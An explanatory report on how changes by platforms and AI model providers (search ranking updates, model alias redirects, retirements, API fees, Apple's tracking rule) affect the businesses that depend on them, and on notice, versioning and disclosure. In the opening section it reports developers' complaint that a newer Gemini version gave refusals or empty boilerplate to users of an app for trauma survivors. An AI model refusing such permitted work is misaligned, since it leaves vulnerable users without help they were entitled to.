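# Notice, versioning and change disclosure when platforms and AI model providers change what businesses depend on

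## Platforms, model providers and the businesses that depend on them

Many businesses rely on services that other companies run and can change at any time. A shop may get most of its visitors from a search engine, and a software firm may build its product on a hosted artificial intelligence model. These businesses often learn of a change from its effects, such as fewer orders or a product that no longer works as it did. The company that runs the service can reduce the damage by giving notice (telling affected businesses before the change takes effect), versioning (keeping the old version available), and disclosing what it changed and when.

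Neil Moncrief's web shop, 2bigfeet.com, sold shoes up to men's size 20. According to the Associated Press story *Big foot shoe salesman laments search-engine change* (2004), the four-year-old site prospered until November 2003, when Google apparently changed how it ranked search results. The shop fell from near the top to about 50th for "men's large-size shoes", though it still came second for "large-sized shoes". Sales dropped sharply and stayed low through the holidays, but Moncrief gave no figures. Google declined to comment, but Danny Sullivan, who edited the trade site Search Engine Watch, confirmed that it had made a big change that affected many sites.

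A software firm had a comparable experience two decades later. It was building an app in which survivors of rape and other trauma write down what happened to them and receive a structured report to take to the police, a lawyer or a therapist. The app ran on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. In a post on Google's developer forum, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, the developers wrote that a new version of the model gave users refusals or empty boilerplate, even with every content filter switched off. Google had released that version on 6 May 2025. Near its end, the announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025), told developers that the name of the March version "now points to the most recent version", so they did not need to do anything to get the improved model. Software that requested the March model now got answers from the May one.

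This redirect may have broken the app, but that is less certain than the thread suggests. The developers did not say which of the two names their app called, and another developer blamed the redirect in a reply. In a further reply, someone argued that Google had meant the model only for testing and feedback, so nobody should have built a product on it.

Moncrief's shoes were the same in December as in October, but fewer buyers found them. In the other case, the survivors could still find the app, but it no longer worked as it was meant to.

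### Who the parties are

A platform is a service through which other businesses reach customers, such as a search engine, a marketplace, an app store or a social network. Its ranking is the order in which it shows businesses, products or pages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), usually called the P2B (platform-to-business) Regulation, defines ranking a little more broadly, as the relative prominence a platform gives to goods or services, or the relevance a search engine gives to its results, whatever technology is used.

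A dependent business is one that would lose much of its revenue or function if a single platform or model provider changed its service. A business can depend on several at once. HouseFresh, a site where Gisele Navarro and her husband review air purifiers, found readers through Google and earned commissions when those readers clicked through to Amazon. The New Straits Times (2024) reported that HouseFresh fell from first place in the rankings after Google's changes of March and April 2024.

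A seller on a marketplace has a contract with the platform, but a shop that only appears in a search engine's unpaid results usually has no contract with the search engine. The P2B Regulation therefore puts such shops in a separate category, the "corporate website user". The difference matters for any duty of notice because a contract gives the platform contact details for the business and a document in which to make commitments.

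A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which others build products. The nearest legal term, "general-purpose AI model", appears in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It means a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many other systems. The company that runs a foundation model and sells access to it is the model provider; Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are leading examples. A business whose product calls a model that someone else provides is a downstream developer. (The AI Act's own term, "downstream provider", also takes in a company that builds its own model into its own product.)

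The downstream developer reaches the model through an API, the interface through which one company's software calls another company's service. The software sends a request that names a model, and the provider's computers send back an answer. The model never leaves those computers. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) contrasts this with the ordinary software components that programmers borrow from one another, which change for a user when that user picks up, tests and adopts a new version. A hosted model can change while its version number and web address stay the same.

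### What a model's name refers to

Providers sell models under two kinds of names. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model with its own identifier, often including a date, as in "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". An alias, such as "gpt-4o", is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. Developers can keep the same version by using the snapshot's name in their product, which is called pinning. If they use the alias, they get whichever version the provider has assigned to it that day.

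Google puts the word "latest" in aliases that it moves to each new release, but other aliases are harder to spot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has no date, refers to one fixed snapshot, whereas the similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias. Google used a Gemini name containing a date as an alias, though developers had taken it for a snapshot. Pinning therefore works only if the provider keeps the name pointing to the same model.

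A model snapshot does not guarantee identical answers, even though its weights, the numbers produced by training, stay fixed. Anthropic warns that the software around the weights can change, occasionally causing small differences in behaviour.

A silent update is a change that a provider makes to the behaviour of what it serves under a name, without disclosing the version affected and the date. Behavioural drift is a change over time, measurable by outsiders, in a model's answers to the same requests. An update may leave a particular customer's answers unchanged, and answers may shift for reasons unrelated to the model. Google gave no advance notice of the Gemini redirect but published the versions and the date on the day itself, so the redirect was not silent by this definition, although developers on Google's forum called it that.

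Retirement is the date on which a provider stops serving a model version, and deprecation is the announcement that this will happen.

### What makes a business dependent

Dependence comes from investments that a business cannot move elsewhere, a shortage of substitutes, and a partner that knows of changes first. Heavy use alone does not make a business dependent. A café that buys all its flour from one mill can buy from another next week.

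Moncrief could sell his stock of shoes anywhere, but a place near the top of Google's results has no value outside Google. The equivalent for a downstream developer is knowing which instructions work on a given model and which mistakes to check for. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses this with a two-period formal model. A business first adapts an established developer's AI model, and a rival's model becomes available afterwards. The experience the business has gained makes it cheaper to stay with the same family of models. Publicly reusable resources reduce that advantage, because the business can use them to adapt the rival's model too.

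Businesses differ widely in how much they have invested in one model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined public code changes in which developers moved off models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. When the product only sent the model written instructions, the median change added 6 lines of code. When the developer had fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on their own examples, the median was 693 lines, because the extra training does not carry over to a new model. The larger figure rests on 62 cases, and line counts do not include the hours a team spends on testing. Adapting a model deepens a company's dependence on the provider, but *Foundation models in brief* (2022) notes that adaptation tends to need modest data and training, which might make switching easier.

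Whether a business can find a substitute for a platform also depends on its circumstances. Two editors of search-engine news sites told the Associated Press that online shops should not rely on search engines alone. Moncrief agreed that this was good advice for a bookseller. But the 2 to 3 percent of people whom regular shoe shops cannot fit have no magazine, church or political party in common, so there was no obvious place to advertise to them. Moncrief and his partner had rented a billboard beside an interstate highway, with fair success, and were talking to competitors about sharing more billboards.

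A downstream developer seems better placed, with several providers to choose from. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) was pessimistic about that choice, predicting that the gap between what industry can train and what is open to everyone would probably stay large because the strongest models need vast data and computing power. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have multiplied since, and a business that runs its own copy has a version that no provider can withdraw. Still, few developers leave their provider. Of 2,236 code changes in Kim's data that named the new model, 8% went to a different provider, and a further 16% added a second provider beside the first. This does not prove that substitutes were lacking, since developers also stay when they are content with their provider, and moving to its successor model usually takes the smallest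 edit.

A company that runs a service also knows what it is going to change, and roughly when, before anyone outside does. The EU's P2B Regulation describes a wider imbalance in bargaining power. As businesses come to depend on platforms to reach consumers, platforms can in effect act unilaterally, and search engines can do the same to websites with which they have no contract. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, raises a similar concern about AI models. *Foundation Model Versioning*, an entry in its catalogue of AI risks, warns that a provider may alter a model or its configuration without telling customers, so that the answers differ from those the customer tested.

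### Notice, versioning and disclosure

Notice, versioning and disclosure are separate duties, though people who complain about an unannounced change often ask for all three together. A provider can meet any one of them while neglecting the others. OpenAI's practice includes an example of each.

On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down both the alias "gpt-5" and the dated snapshot behind it on 11 December, giving customers six months to prepare. Customers cannot keep the old version, although OpenAI says dedicated capacity may be available to some. In the notice, OpenAI recommends a replacement but does not explain how the new model's answers will differ. It advises customers to run their own requests through both models and compare the results.

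OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for 25 September 2026 records a fix to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI had released three days earlier. A bug had made the models worse at understanding images, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. The changelog has no earlier entry announcing the fix and mentions no way to keep using the models as they were.

A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, best illustrates versioning alone. A developer asked when "gpt-4o" had begun to point to the August 2024 snapshot. Another user posted a long list of aliases and the snapshots behind them. The list still included the May 2024 snapshot, so anyone who preferred it could pin it. But the only answer about the date was "about a month after the new model's release". OpenAI may well have published the date somewhere, but a customer who looked for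 it did not find it.

These duties address different parts of the problem. Notice removes the provider's head start. Versioning gives a business time to rebuild what it has invested and lets it use the old version in the meantime. Disclosure after a change does not prevent damage, but it lets a business that sees odd results identify the cause and stop searching its own code for the fault. None of these duties creates a substitute where none exists, and some companies favour substitutes instead. In July 2026, a coalition of model developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations argued that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid lock-in.

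Any such duty also needs a threshold for what counts as a material change, meaning one large enough to trigger the duty. Where to draw that line is in dispute, and the Gemini redirect shows why. Google presented the May version as an improvement that required no action. In a second forum thread, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one developer agreed that it followed instructions better, another reported that their firm's internal tests were now failing in many cases, and a third described rewriting prompts at length to get back what the March model had done unasked. A provider that judges a change by its average effect will miss the customers whose systems it breaks.

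### Behaviour, terms and access

Companies change three things about a service, and each leaves different traces.

| What changes | On a platform | At a model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking or behaviour | Google reorders its search results in November 2003 | Google answers requests for the March Gemini model with the May one |
| Written terms | A marketplace rewrites its contract with sellers | OpenAI cuts the price of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 |
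| Access | An app store removes an app | OpenAI shuts down its Assistants API in August 2026 |

A business can identify a change in terms by comparing the old and new text, and it will usually notice lost access because its listing is gone or every request fails. Changes in ranking or model behaviour are harder to detect because there is no text to compare, so the business has to infer them from falling sales or from answers that look wrong. The P2B Regulation similarly separates terms (Article 3), restricting or ending access (Article 4) and ranking (Article 5), with different obligations for each.

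One decision can fall under two of these headings. When Google redirected the March name, it ended access to one model and changed the behaviour that developers saw under that name. If it had let the old name fail, every affected product would have stopped, and every affected developer would have known why. The redirect kept the products running but hid the switch from anyone who had not read the announcement. Some developers later found through their own tests that the March model was still available through Vertex AI, Google's other route to its models.

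Moncrief's shop and the survivors' app are single cases told by the people who lost out, so it would be rash to base rules on them. Better evidence is needed to determine how past platform changes affected the businesses that depended on them, whether laws requiring notice made any difference, and which duties of notice, versioning and disclosure should bind AI model providers.

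## Ranking changes and their effect on dependent businesses

Google changed its ranking formula, Moncrief's shoe shop moved down the results, fewer people clicked through to it, and fewer people bought shoes. A shop owner notices the drop in sales first and may never learn that the formula changed. A new formula doesn't always reduce a shop's sales, because many positions stay the same and a shop that moves down loses little if its customers search for it by name.

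A ranking formula scores each page or product and sorts the list by score. *Do Search Engines Increase Concentration in Media Markets?* (Calzada, Duch-Brown and Gil, 2023) describes Google's formula as a combination of how well a page answers the query and how authoritative the website appears, which depends partly on links from other sites. Google adjusts the formula almost daily, mostly without anyone noticing. A few times a year it releases a larger "core update", which applies to every language and region.

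One such update came in August 2024. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) compared the first ten results for the same queries in June and August of that year. The average overlap was 0.31 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of pages that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. For two lists of ten, this means that slightly fewer than five pages stayed. Google had earlier displayed a warning about the quality of the results for these queries, so their results probably change more than most. Some of the turnover would also have happened without the update.

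### What a position is worth

Hotels at the top of a travel site get more clicks, but the site puts them there because customers tend to like them. The only sure way to separate the effect of position from customers' preferences is to shuffle the list. Expedia released data on 166,036 searches from an experiment that ran from November 2012 to June 2013, and about a third of those searches showed hotels in random order. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) used the shuffled lists to measure how much position alone matters.

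| Position in the list | Extra chance of a click, compared with position 21 or lower | Extra chance of a booking after a click |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 6.2 percentage points | 0.0 |
| 6 to 10 | 2.7 | −0.1 |
| 11 to 15 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| 16 to 20 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

None of the figures in the last column differs from zero by more than chance would produce, so a hotel's place in the list had no detectable effect once customers had opened its page. *Managing Congestion in Two-Sided Platforms* (2023) reports the same pattern for rental rooms. People clicked less on rooms lower down the list, but those who did click were just as likely to request the room. Position therefore affects sales through clicks, and a business that loses 30% of its clicks from a list should expect to lose about 30% of the sales it made through that list.

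Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, studied the same experiment and found such a match. Moving a hotel from the middle of an average list to the top, a rise of 13 places, added about 40% of the average hotel's clicks and 38% of its bookings. Cheaper hotels and hotels that customers liked gained more from a higher place, so they stand to lose more from a lower one.

On the lists that Expedia ordered itself, hotels near the top were also booked more often after a click, because they were better hotels. A study of only those lists would therefore attribute some of the effect of quality to position. The journal version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the value of one position to a consumer at $1.92 on average, while Ursu's survey of earlier work that did not use shuffled lists includes an estimate as high as $35. The same bias affects most accounts of search updates,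 since a site that falls in the rankings may already have had worse pages.

The Expedia data include only searches in which the customer clicked at least once, and they cover a single page of hotels. Google's first page of results gets about 71% of clicks and its second less than 5.5%, according to industry figures cited by Calzada and colleagues. Slipping from tenth to eleventh place on Google therefore probably loses a business far more clicks than slipping one place on Expedia.

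### Panda, 2011

Google announced the update later known as Panda on the evening of 24 February 2011, after it had taken effect. According to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), the change noticeably affected 11.8% of queries and aimed to lower the ranking of sites that copied others or added little of value. In April Google (2011) extended it to all English-language users and added signals based on user feedback. These signals noticeably affected about 2% of US queries. Google also reported that many publishers were getting more traffic. On 6 May, ten weeks after the first announcement, Google published detailed advice for the owners of affected sites in *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011). It told them to concentrate on their visitors' experience and worry less about Google's ranking formula.

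The best-known loser was Demand Media, the company behind the how-to site eHow. It paid freelancers to write about two million articles a year answering common search queries. Weintraub (2011), in *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?*, cited estimates from Sistrix, a firm that tracks search rankings, in which eHow held its place after the first round of Panda while rivals such as Mahalo fell.

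After a later round, Sistrix estimated that eHow's visibility in search had dropped by 66% in two months. Adweek's *Demand Media* reported that the company rejected the figure as significantly overstated. Fortune (2011) reported in November that the company put the fall in its visits from search engines at 20%. Both figures may be right, because a visibility index estimates how prominently a site appears for a sample of queries and does not count visitors. By September 2013 eHow had 46.3 million US visitors a month, down from 70.5 million in March 2011, according to the comScore figures in the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. That 34% fall took place over two and a half years, and much besides Panda could have drawn visitors away in that time.

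### Core updates and European newspapers, 2018 to 2020

Calzada and colleagues studied a broader sample of daily visits to 606 news outlets in 15 European countries, across nine Google core updates between 2018 and 2020. Search engines supplied about 35% of visits to news outlets in the European Union. The updates slightly reduced the number of queries for which the average outlet appeared in Google's first ten results.

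This small average combines large swings in both directions. The March 2019 update had the biggest effect on the outlets, a negative one, but the June and September 2019 updates made up for it. The January and May 2020 updates pushed the outlets down again, and the December 2020 update lifted them. The three updates that search specialists regarded as the biggest made the news market about 1% less concentrated, and the other six made it about 0.8% more concentrated.

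The effect on visits is harder to measure. In a simple comparison, an outlet with 1% more first-page queries had 0.09% more search visits. When Calzada and colleagues used only the changes in first-page queries that the updates caused, the figure was 6.6%. They think the gap arises because the updates affected outlets so differently. Another possible reason is that the updates changed the average outlet's first-page queries so little that a small error in measuring the change becomes a large error in the result. The study gives better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Because each update applied to every site at once, the study also has no unaffected outlets for comparison, so it compares the week after an update with other weeks.

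### Google's updates of 2023 and 2024

In September 2023 Google released its "helpful content" update, which aimed to rank pages written for readers above pages written to attract search traffic. *Google's Helpful Content Update* (Lancheres) dates the update to 14–28 September. Some sites lost most of their audience. PPC Land reported that Test Coches, a Spanish car site founded in 2014, lost three million monthly readers.

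Google explained its next big change more fully. *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), published on 5 March, told site owners that the rollout would take about a month, set out new rules against mass-produced pages and other tricks, and opened a feedback form until 31 May. Google had expected the work to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%. When the rollout ended, a Google spokesperson told Search Engine Land that the cut, by Google's own measure, was closer to 45%. HouseFresh, the air-purifier review site, lost its first place during this update, as the previous section described.

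In March 2024, the trade site Search Engine Roundtable (2024) had not heard of any site that had recovered from the ranking drops of September 2023. By November 2024, 88 of the about 400 affected sites that search consultant Glenn Gabe was tracking had gained at least 20% since that August's core update, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *22% Of Sites Hit By Google's Helpful Content Update Are Up 20%+* (2024). Most of the rest had gained nothing, and full recoveries were rare. Gabe's consultancy, GSQi, saw a stronger recovery only with the June 2025 core update, when some sites that had lost all visibility began to reappear. PPC Land reported that HouseFresh also made a notable recovery.

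Gabe's list is the best public record of what happened to these sites, but it includes only sites that lost rankings. Without a matching list of similar sites that kept theirs, nobody can tell how much traffic the listed sites would have lost anyway. The list is more useful for showing how long a business may have to wait for a chance to regain its position. The first partial recoveries took 11 months, and many of the others took 21.

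### AI-written answers above the results

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews by default in the United States. An AI Overview is a generated answer above the search results, with links to some of the pages it draws on. A site can keep its ranking and still lose visitors, because people read the answer without clicking a link.

The evidence on AI Overviews is better than for any earlier change because researchers have tested them in a randomised experiment. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 unpaid results per search, compared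 with 0.61 for people who did not, a fall of 38%. Most of the lost clicks would have gone to the first three results. Participants who saw overviews did not search more often and were no more satisfied with the results. A revised version of the paper in June put the fall at 39.8%, according to PPC Land. The Indian School of Business' *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* adds that the researchers found no sign that the remaining visits were of higher quality.

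A business's own before-and-after traffic numbers can include losses that the platform's change did not cause. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared pages affected by Google's AI Overviews with unaffected pages, using about 500,000 Wikipedia articles that exist in both English and German. After May 2024, the average English article's monthly visits from search fell from 4,222 to 3,559, or 15.7%. Visits to the German versions also fell, from 624 to 557, or 10.8%, although Google did not yet show overviews by default in Germany. The English articles kept 84.3% of their visits and the German ones 89.2%, a ratio of 94.5%, so overviews account for a fall of about 5.5%. The same comparison with French articles gives 4.8%.

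The fall at Wikipedia is much smaller than the one in the experiment because it is an average that includes people and searches without overviews. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed overviews on only some searches there.

Other figures come from weaker designs. In the browsing records behind *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The study makes no causal claim, because the questions that trigger an overview differ from other questions. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, in which the median member's visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 were 10% lower than a year earlier. Twice as many members reported losses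 as gains.

Since 31 August 2026, Google has let any website withdraw from AI Overviews without losing its place in ordinary search, as a result of an order from the British competition authority, but almost none have done so. In *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, Liu (2026) found that more than 99.5% of sites that had already blocked AI companies from collecting their text still appeared as sources in overviews a week after the option opened. This is poor evidence that overviews do no harm, because a site that withdraws alone loses the few clicks its citations bring, while the overview still appears and cites a competitor instead.

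### Who gains, and who deserved to lose

When one page moves down a ranking, another moves up. Google's claim in 2011 that many publishers had gained from its Panda update was self-interested, but it nearly follows from how rankings work. Businesses that lose from a ranking change are much more likely to speak publicly about it than those that gain, so press coverage makes the change look worse than it was for businesses as a group.

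The total is not quite fixed, however. Ursu simulated ranking hotels on Expedia by how much customers were likely to value them, and predicted at least 2.55% more bookings than under the company's own order. A better formula can therefore increase the total as well as divide it differently, whereas AI Overviews reduce it. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, clicks on advertisements and the number of searches stayed the same, so the visits that publishers lost did not go to other websites.

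Some of the sites that lost rankings deserved to. *Fortune* noted that Demand Media's articles included a guide to putting on a Speedo, and readers lost little when such pages dropped. But Google's intention to demote poor pages does not prove that an update did so. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* found that the search results of August 2024 had changed a great deal without becoming clearly more reliable. Either the sites that recovered in June 2025 had improved in the meantime, or the September 2023 formula had misjudged them, and their owners cannot tell which.

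### What a fall costs one shop

A hypothetical shop illustrates how these percentages affect cash. It sells €40,000 of goods a month and pays half of that to suppliers. Wages, rent and software take another €18,000, leaving a surplus of €2,000. The shop has €14,000 in the bank. Search brings in 60% of its visitors, who buy as often as the others, so €24,000 of its monthly sales depends on search.

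A new formula then moves the shop from the first five results to the next five. Ursu's table gives the gap in click rates between those two groups. Combined with Greminger's average click rate of 4.39%, it implies that about 8% of customers who saw a hotel in the first group clicked on it, compared with about 5% in the second, a fall of about 40%. If the shop's sales fall by the same proportion, they drop by €9,600 a month. Because the shop also buys less stock, it loses only half of that, €4,800, and its monthly surplus of €2,000 becomes a deficit of €2,800. The money in the bank lasts five months, or about 22 weeks.

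The result depends heavily on the share of visitors who come from search.

| Visitors from search | Lost sales per month | Monthly result after the fall | Time until the cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €3,200 | €400 surplus | Does not run out |
| 40% | €6,400 | €1,200 deficit | About 51 weeks |
| 60% | €9,600 | €2,800 deficit | About 22 weeks |
| 80% | €12,800 | €4,400 deficit | About 14 weeks |

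With 60% of its visitors coming from search, the shop would run out of money six months before the first of Gabe's sites began to recover. It could survive only by cutting costs or finding customers elsewhere.

### The harm of not knowing

The shop loses €4,800 a month because of its new position, and it would lose that much even if Google had warned it a year ahead and explained every detail. Without that information, it loses more. If the owner could cut costs by €2,800 a month once it was clear that the loss would last, each month spent looking for a fault in the website or waiting for sales to recover would cost the shop €2,800, a fifth of its reserve. An owner who had just ordered stock for the busy season would lose more.

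None of the studies above measures these two costs separately, but some offer indirect evidence. Google publicly confirmed the nine core updates in Calzada and colleagues' study, so outlets could know at once that the formula had changed, but they still appeared on the first page for fewer queries 8 to 14 days later. Publishers had known about AI Overviews for a year and a half when Agarwal and Sen measured a 38% loss of clicks. In both cases, knowing about the change did little to undo the loss, and most of the damage seems to come from the change itself.

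Explaining a ranking change may help site owners less than they expect. In October 2018 Google told them that there was nothing in particular to "fix" after a core update, and that it announced these updates so that owners would not try to change things that were not at fault. If this is right, announcements are useful mainly because they prevent wasted work. Estimates of how long a site needs to adjust to a new formula run from two weeks to six months, and an owner who does not know the formula has changed may spend that time rewriting pages that were fine.

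Google also has a reason to keep its ranking formula secret, because sites that knew exactly how it worked would write pages to exploit it. That reason applies to the weights in the formula, but not to the date of a change or the kinds of page it was meant to affect. Knowing those two facts would have let the owner of the invented shop stop looking for a fault in the website.

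## Changes to platform rules and access, and their effect

Unlike most ranking changes, a new fee, contract term or limit on data usually comes as a written rule with a starting date. The business therefore knows who caused its loss, but it may lose much more than the share of customers it would lose by falling in the rankings. If the platform closes a shop's account, for example, the shop loses every customer who came through that platform at once.

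The hypothetical shop from the previous section sells €40,000 of goods a month, makes a surplus of €2,000 and has €14,000 in the bank. If 60% of its sales came through a marketplace instead of a search engine, and the marketplace closed its account, the shop would lose €24,000 of sales a month. It would save €12,000 on stock, so its surplus would become a deficit of €10,000 and its money would run out in about six weeks, compared with 22 weeks after the fall in the rankings.

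After a price rise, a business with good margins pays and carries on, but one whose margin is smaller than the increase has in effect lost its access.

### How often businesses meet such changes

The fullest survey predates the P2B Regulation, and the European Commission used it to argue for that law. De Bas, Batura and colleagues, in *Business-to-Business relations in the online platform environment* (2017), surveyed businesses that reach customers through marketplaces, app stores, travel sites and social media. According to the Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), 3,549 businesses completed the survey, and 46% had experienced problems with a platform. Among heavy users, which made more than half their turnover through platforms, the share was 75%.

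| Problem | Share of businesses with problems | Share of all businesses surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden changes of terms | 19% | about 9% |
| Conditions of access, including removal from the platform | 15% | about 7% |
| Bias in the platform's search results | 12% | about 6% |
| Suspended account | 11% | about 5% |

The last column multiplies each figure by 46%. In a footnote, the Commission puts sudden changes at 7% of all businesses, because there it counts 37% of businesses, not 46%, as having had problems. Roughly one business in eleven to fourteen therefore reported trouble with a sudden change of terms. This was more common than complaints about ranking, though one business could report several problems.

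Businesses were less critical when asked about terms in general. In the survey, 20% disagreed or strongly disagreed that "the contractual terms, conditions and related practices of a platform are fair". Most of those said their main reason was that they could not negotiate.

These percentages may be too high or too low. The researchers combined three questionnaires, one of which was open to anyone on the Commission's website, and businesses with a grievance are more likely to fill in such a form. The Commission instead suspected underreporting, because some businesses feared that platforms would retaliate if they complained. Some firms reported losing between 20% and 95% of their turnover after sudden changes, but the Commission did not extrapolate from these cases, and they do not show how much firms usually lose.

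Businesses also need to know about the written rules that affect them. A study of about 100 platforms' terms found that almost half gave the platform an explicit right to change them unilaterally. The Commission found that some marketplaces announced new rules on returns through a link in a routine email, so a seller who did not click on it would learn of the change from a customer's complaint. Platforms often suspended businesses without clearly stating their reasons, leaving the businesses unsure what to put right.

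Mandel and van Welsum (2018), in *Perceptions versus Reality*, defended the platforms. They argued that a company with millions of sellers cannot negotiate with each of them, and that trying to would raise its fees. More warning before a removal would, in their view, help sellers of fakes as well as sellers who had made an honest mistake. They also argued that platforms have little reason to drive sellers away, since a business can use several platforms and move between them.

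The argument about fraud is good for decisions on single accounts but much weaker against notice of a new fee or returns policy, which applies to every seller and gives a fraudster little to exploit. Small firms disagreed about how easy it is to switch platforms. In a 2016 Eurobarometer survey, 54% of those using online marketplaces thought they could easily move to another if the terms changed for the worse, and 35% thought they could not.

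Businesses still reported problems with platforms after the P2B Regulation began to apply. ShelfLife's *CCPC publishes results of survey on Platform-to-Business regulations* (2023) describes feedback that Ireland's competition authority gathered in autumn 2022 from over 170 businesses, many of which had had difficulties with platforms. The sample is too small and too different from the Commission's to tell whether problems had become less common.

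### Twitter and Reddit, 2023

In January 2023 Twitter, the social network now called X, cut off Tweetbot, Twitterrific and other independent apps for reading it, without warning their developers. It added the rule banning such apps to its developer terms about a week later. On 2 February Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API on 9 February, which gave businesses very little time to budget for the new fees or rewrite their products. It then postponed the date and published its new price tiers only at the end of March, keeping a small free allowance for posting.

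Reddit gave longer notice. It announced in April 2023 that it would charge for heavy use of its API, but developers learned the price only at the end of May, leaving them a month to budget before charges began on 1 July. Christian Selig, who made the reading app Apollo, calculated that the app would owe about $20 million a year, and closed it on 30 June. Several other apps also closed, but Relay stayed open by charging its users a monthly fee.

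More notice would have saved Selig some money. He had sold yearly subscriptions and faced refunding the unused months. With a year's warning, he could have stopped selling them and let the existing ones run out. Apollo still could not have paid $20 million. The apps that made the news were large and popular, so their experience may differ from that of the many small tools using the same APIs.

### Apple's tracking rule, 2020 to 2021

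Apple gave far more notice. In June 2020 it announced that iPhone apps would need users' explicit permission to track them for advertising, starting that autumn. Facebook and other developers warned that this would hurt their advertising businesses. On 3 September, Apple postponed the requirement to early 2021 to "give developers the time they need to make the necessary changes" (Gurman, 2020, *Apple delays iPhone ad tracking changes that rattled industry*). On 21 April, IAPP's *Apple's ad-tracking changes take effect April 26* (2021) reported the final date, five days ahead. By then, businesses had known about the rule for ten months, though not the exact day it would take effect.

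The rule concerned the advertising identifier, a number on each iPhone. If someone saw an advertisement for a dog toy on Instagram and then bought the toy in the shop's own app, that app could send the identifier to Meta, which owns Instagram. Meta then knew that the advertisement had worked and could show it to similar people. Apple's *Get ready for AppTrackingTransparency* (2021) told developers that without permission the identifier would be all zeros. About 80% to 85% of users refused permission, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet*.

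Apple gave this notice to app developers, but much of the loss fell on online shops that bought ads on Facebook and Instagram. Many of these shops had no app and no reason to read Apple's messages to developers.

*Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect in two steps, first by comparing campaigns run by the same advertisers. Campaigns aimed at likely buyers relied on tracking data from outside Meta, while those aimed at likely clickers did not. After the rule took effect, the click rate of the buyer campaigns fell by 37% relative to the clicker campaigns. Because the comparison is within each advertiser, the effects of a weak product or a bad season should largely cancel out.

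They then looked at the revenue of 1,801 web shops from 12 months before the change to 18 months after it. They split the shops at the median by the share of their revenue that had come from visitors sent by Facebook and Instagram. Revenue in the two halves moved similarly before April 2021, but a significant gap opened within four months of the change. In the 2024 working paper, the more exposed half lost 39% of its revenue relative to the other half. The version published in *Management Science* estimates the loss at 8% to 40%, depending on the method. Small shops bore most of the loss. In a separate group of 222 shops, those that spent a larger share of their advertising budget on Meta had 28.5% fewer orders from new customers, with no clear change in orders from existing ones.

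The lower part of that range is easier to believe. In the working paper's data, the median shop got about 1% of its revenue from visitors sent by Facebook and Instagram, and 95% of the shops got 18% or less. A typical exposed shop could therefore have lost all of those recorded sales and still lost far less than 40% of its revenue. The records understate the value of the advertisements, since a person who sees one on Instagram and later finds the shop through Google is recorded as coming from Google. But that would have to happen very often to account for a loss that large. The figures also compare exposed shops with others, so any customers who moved from the exposed shops to the others count twice, as a loss on one side and a gain on the other.

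App developers as a group seem to have fared better than these shops. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* compared the App Store with Google Play over 18 months and found that the number of apps on Apple's store fell at first and then quickly recovered. PPC Land reported on a four-year study in which very few apps switched to paid downloads. But neither measure captures income directly, and an app can stay in the store while earning much less.

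### Why ten months did not prevent the losses

Advance notice of Apple's App Tracking Transparency rule did little to move advertisers' spending before the rule took effect in April 2021. Aridor and colleagues found that the split of spending between Meta and Google barely changed in the preceding months, then shifted gradually. The advertisers that had spent most heavily on Meta moved about 5 percentage points of their budgets to Google.

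Waiting was reasonable, since a shop that left Meta before 26 April would have given up sales while its advertisements still worked as well as ever. Apple had announced the rule, but nobody knew how many of the millions of iPhone owners would refuse permission, because they had not yet been asked. Developers also went through what the researchers call "a period of confusion" while Apple clarified the details. Reddit's developers were in a similar position in April 2023, when they knew that a charge was coming but not how large it would be.

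Moving advertising money to another network did not solve the problem either. *Tracking-Based Advertising After Apple's App Tracking Transparency* describes how poorly one advertising network substitutes for another. A shop could advertise on Google, but Google could not provide the customers Meta had found using data from other apps.

This evidence does not show that the notice was useless, because every business had the same ten months and there is no group without notice to compare with. Losses might have been worse if Apple had switched off the identifier overnight in June 2020. At the least, developers would have had to rewrite their apps while their advertising income was already falling.

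### What a business can do with notice

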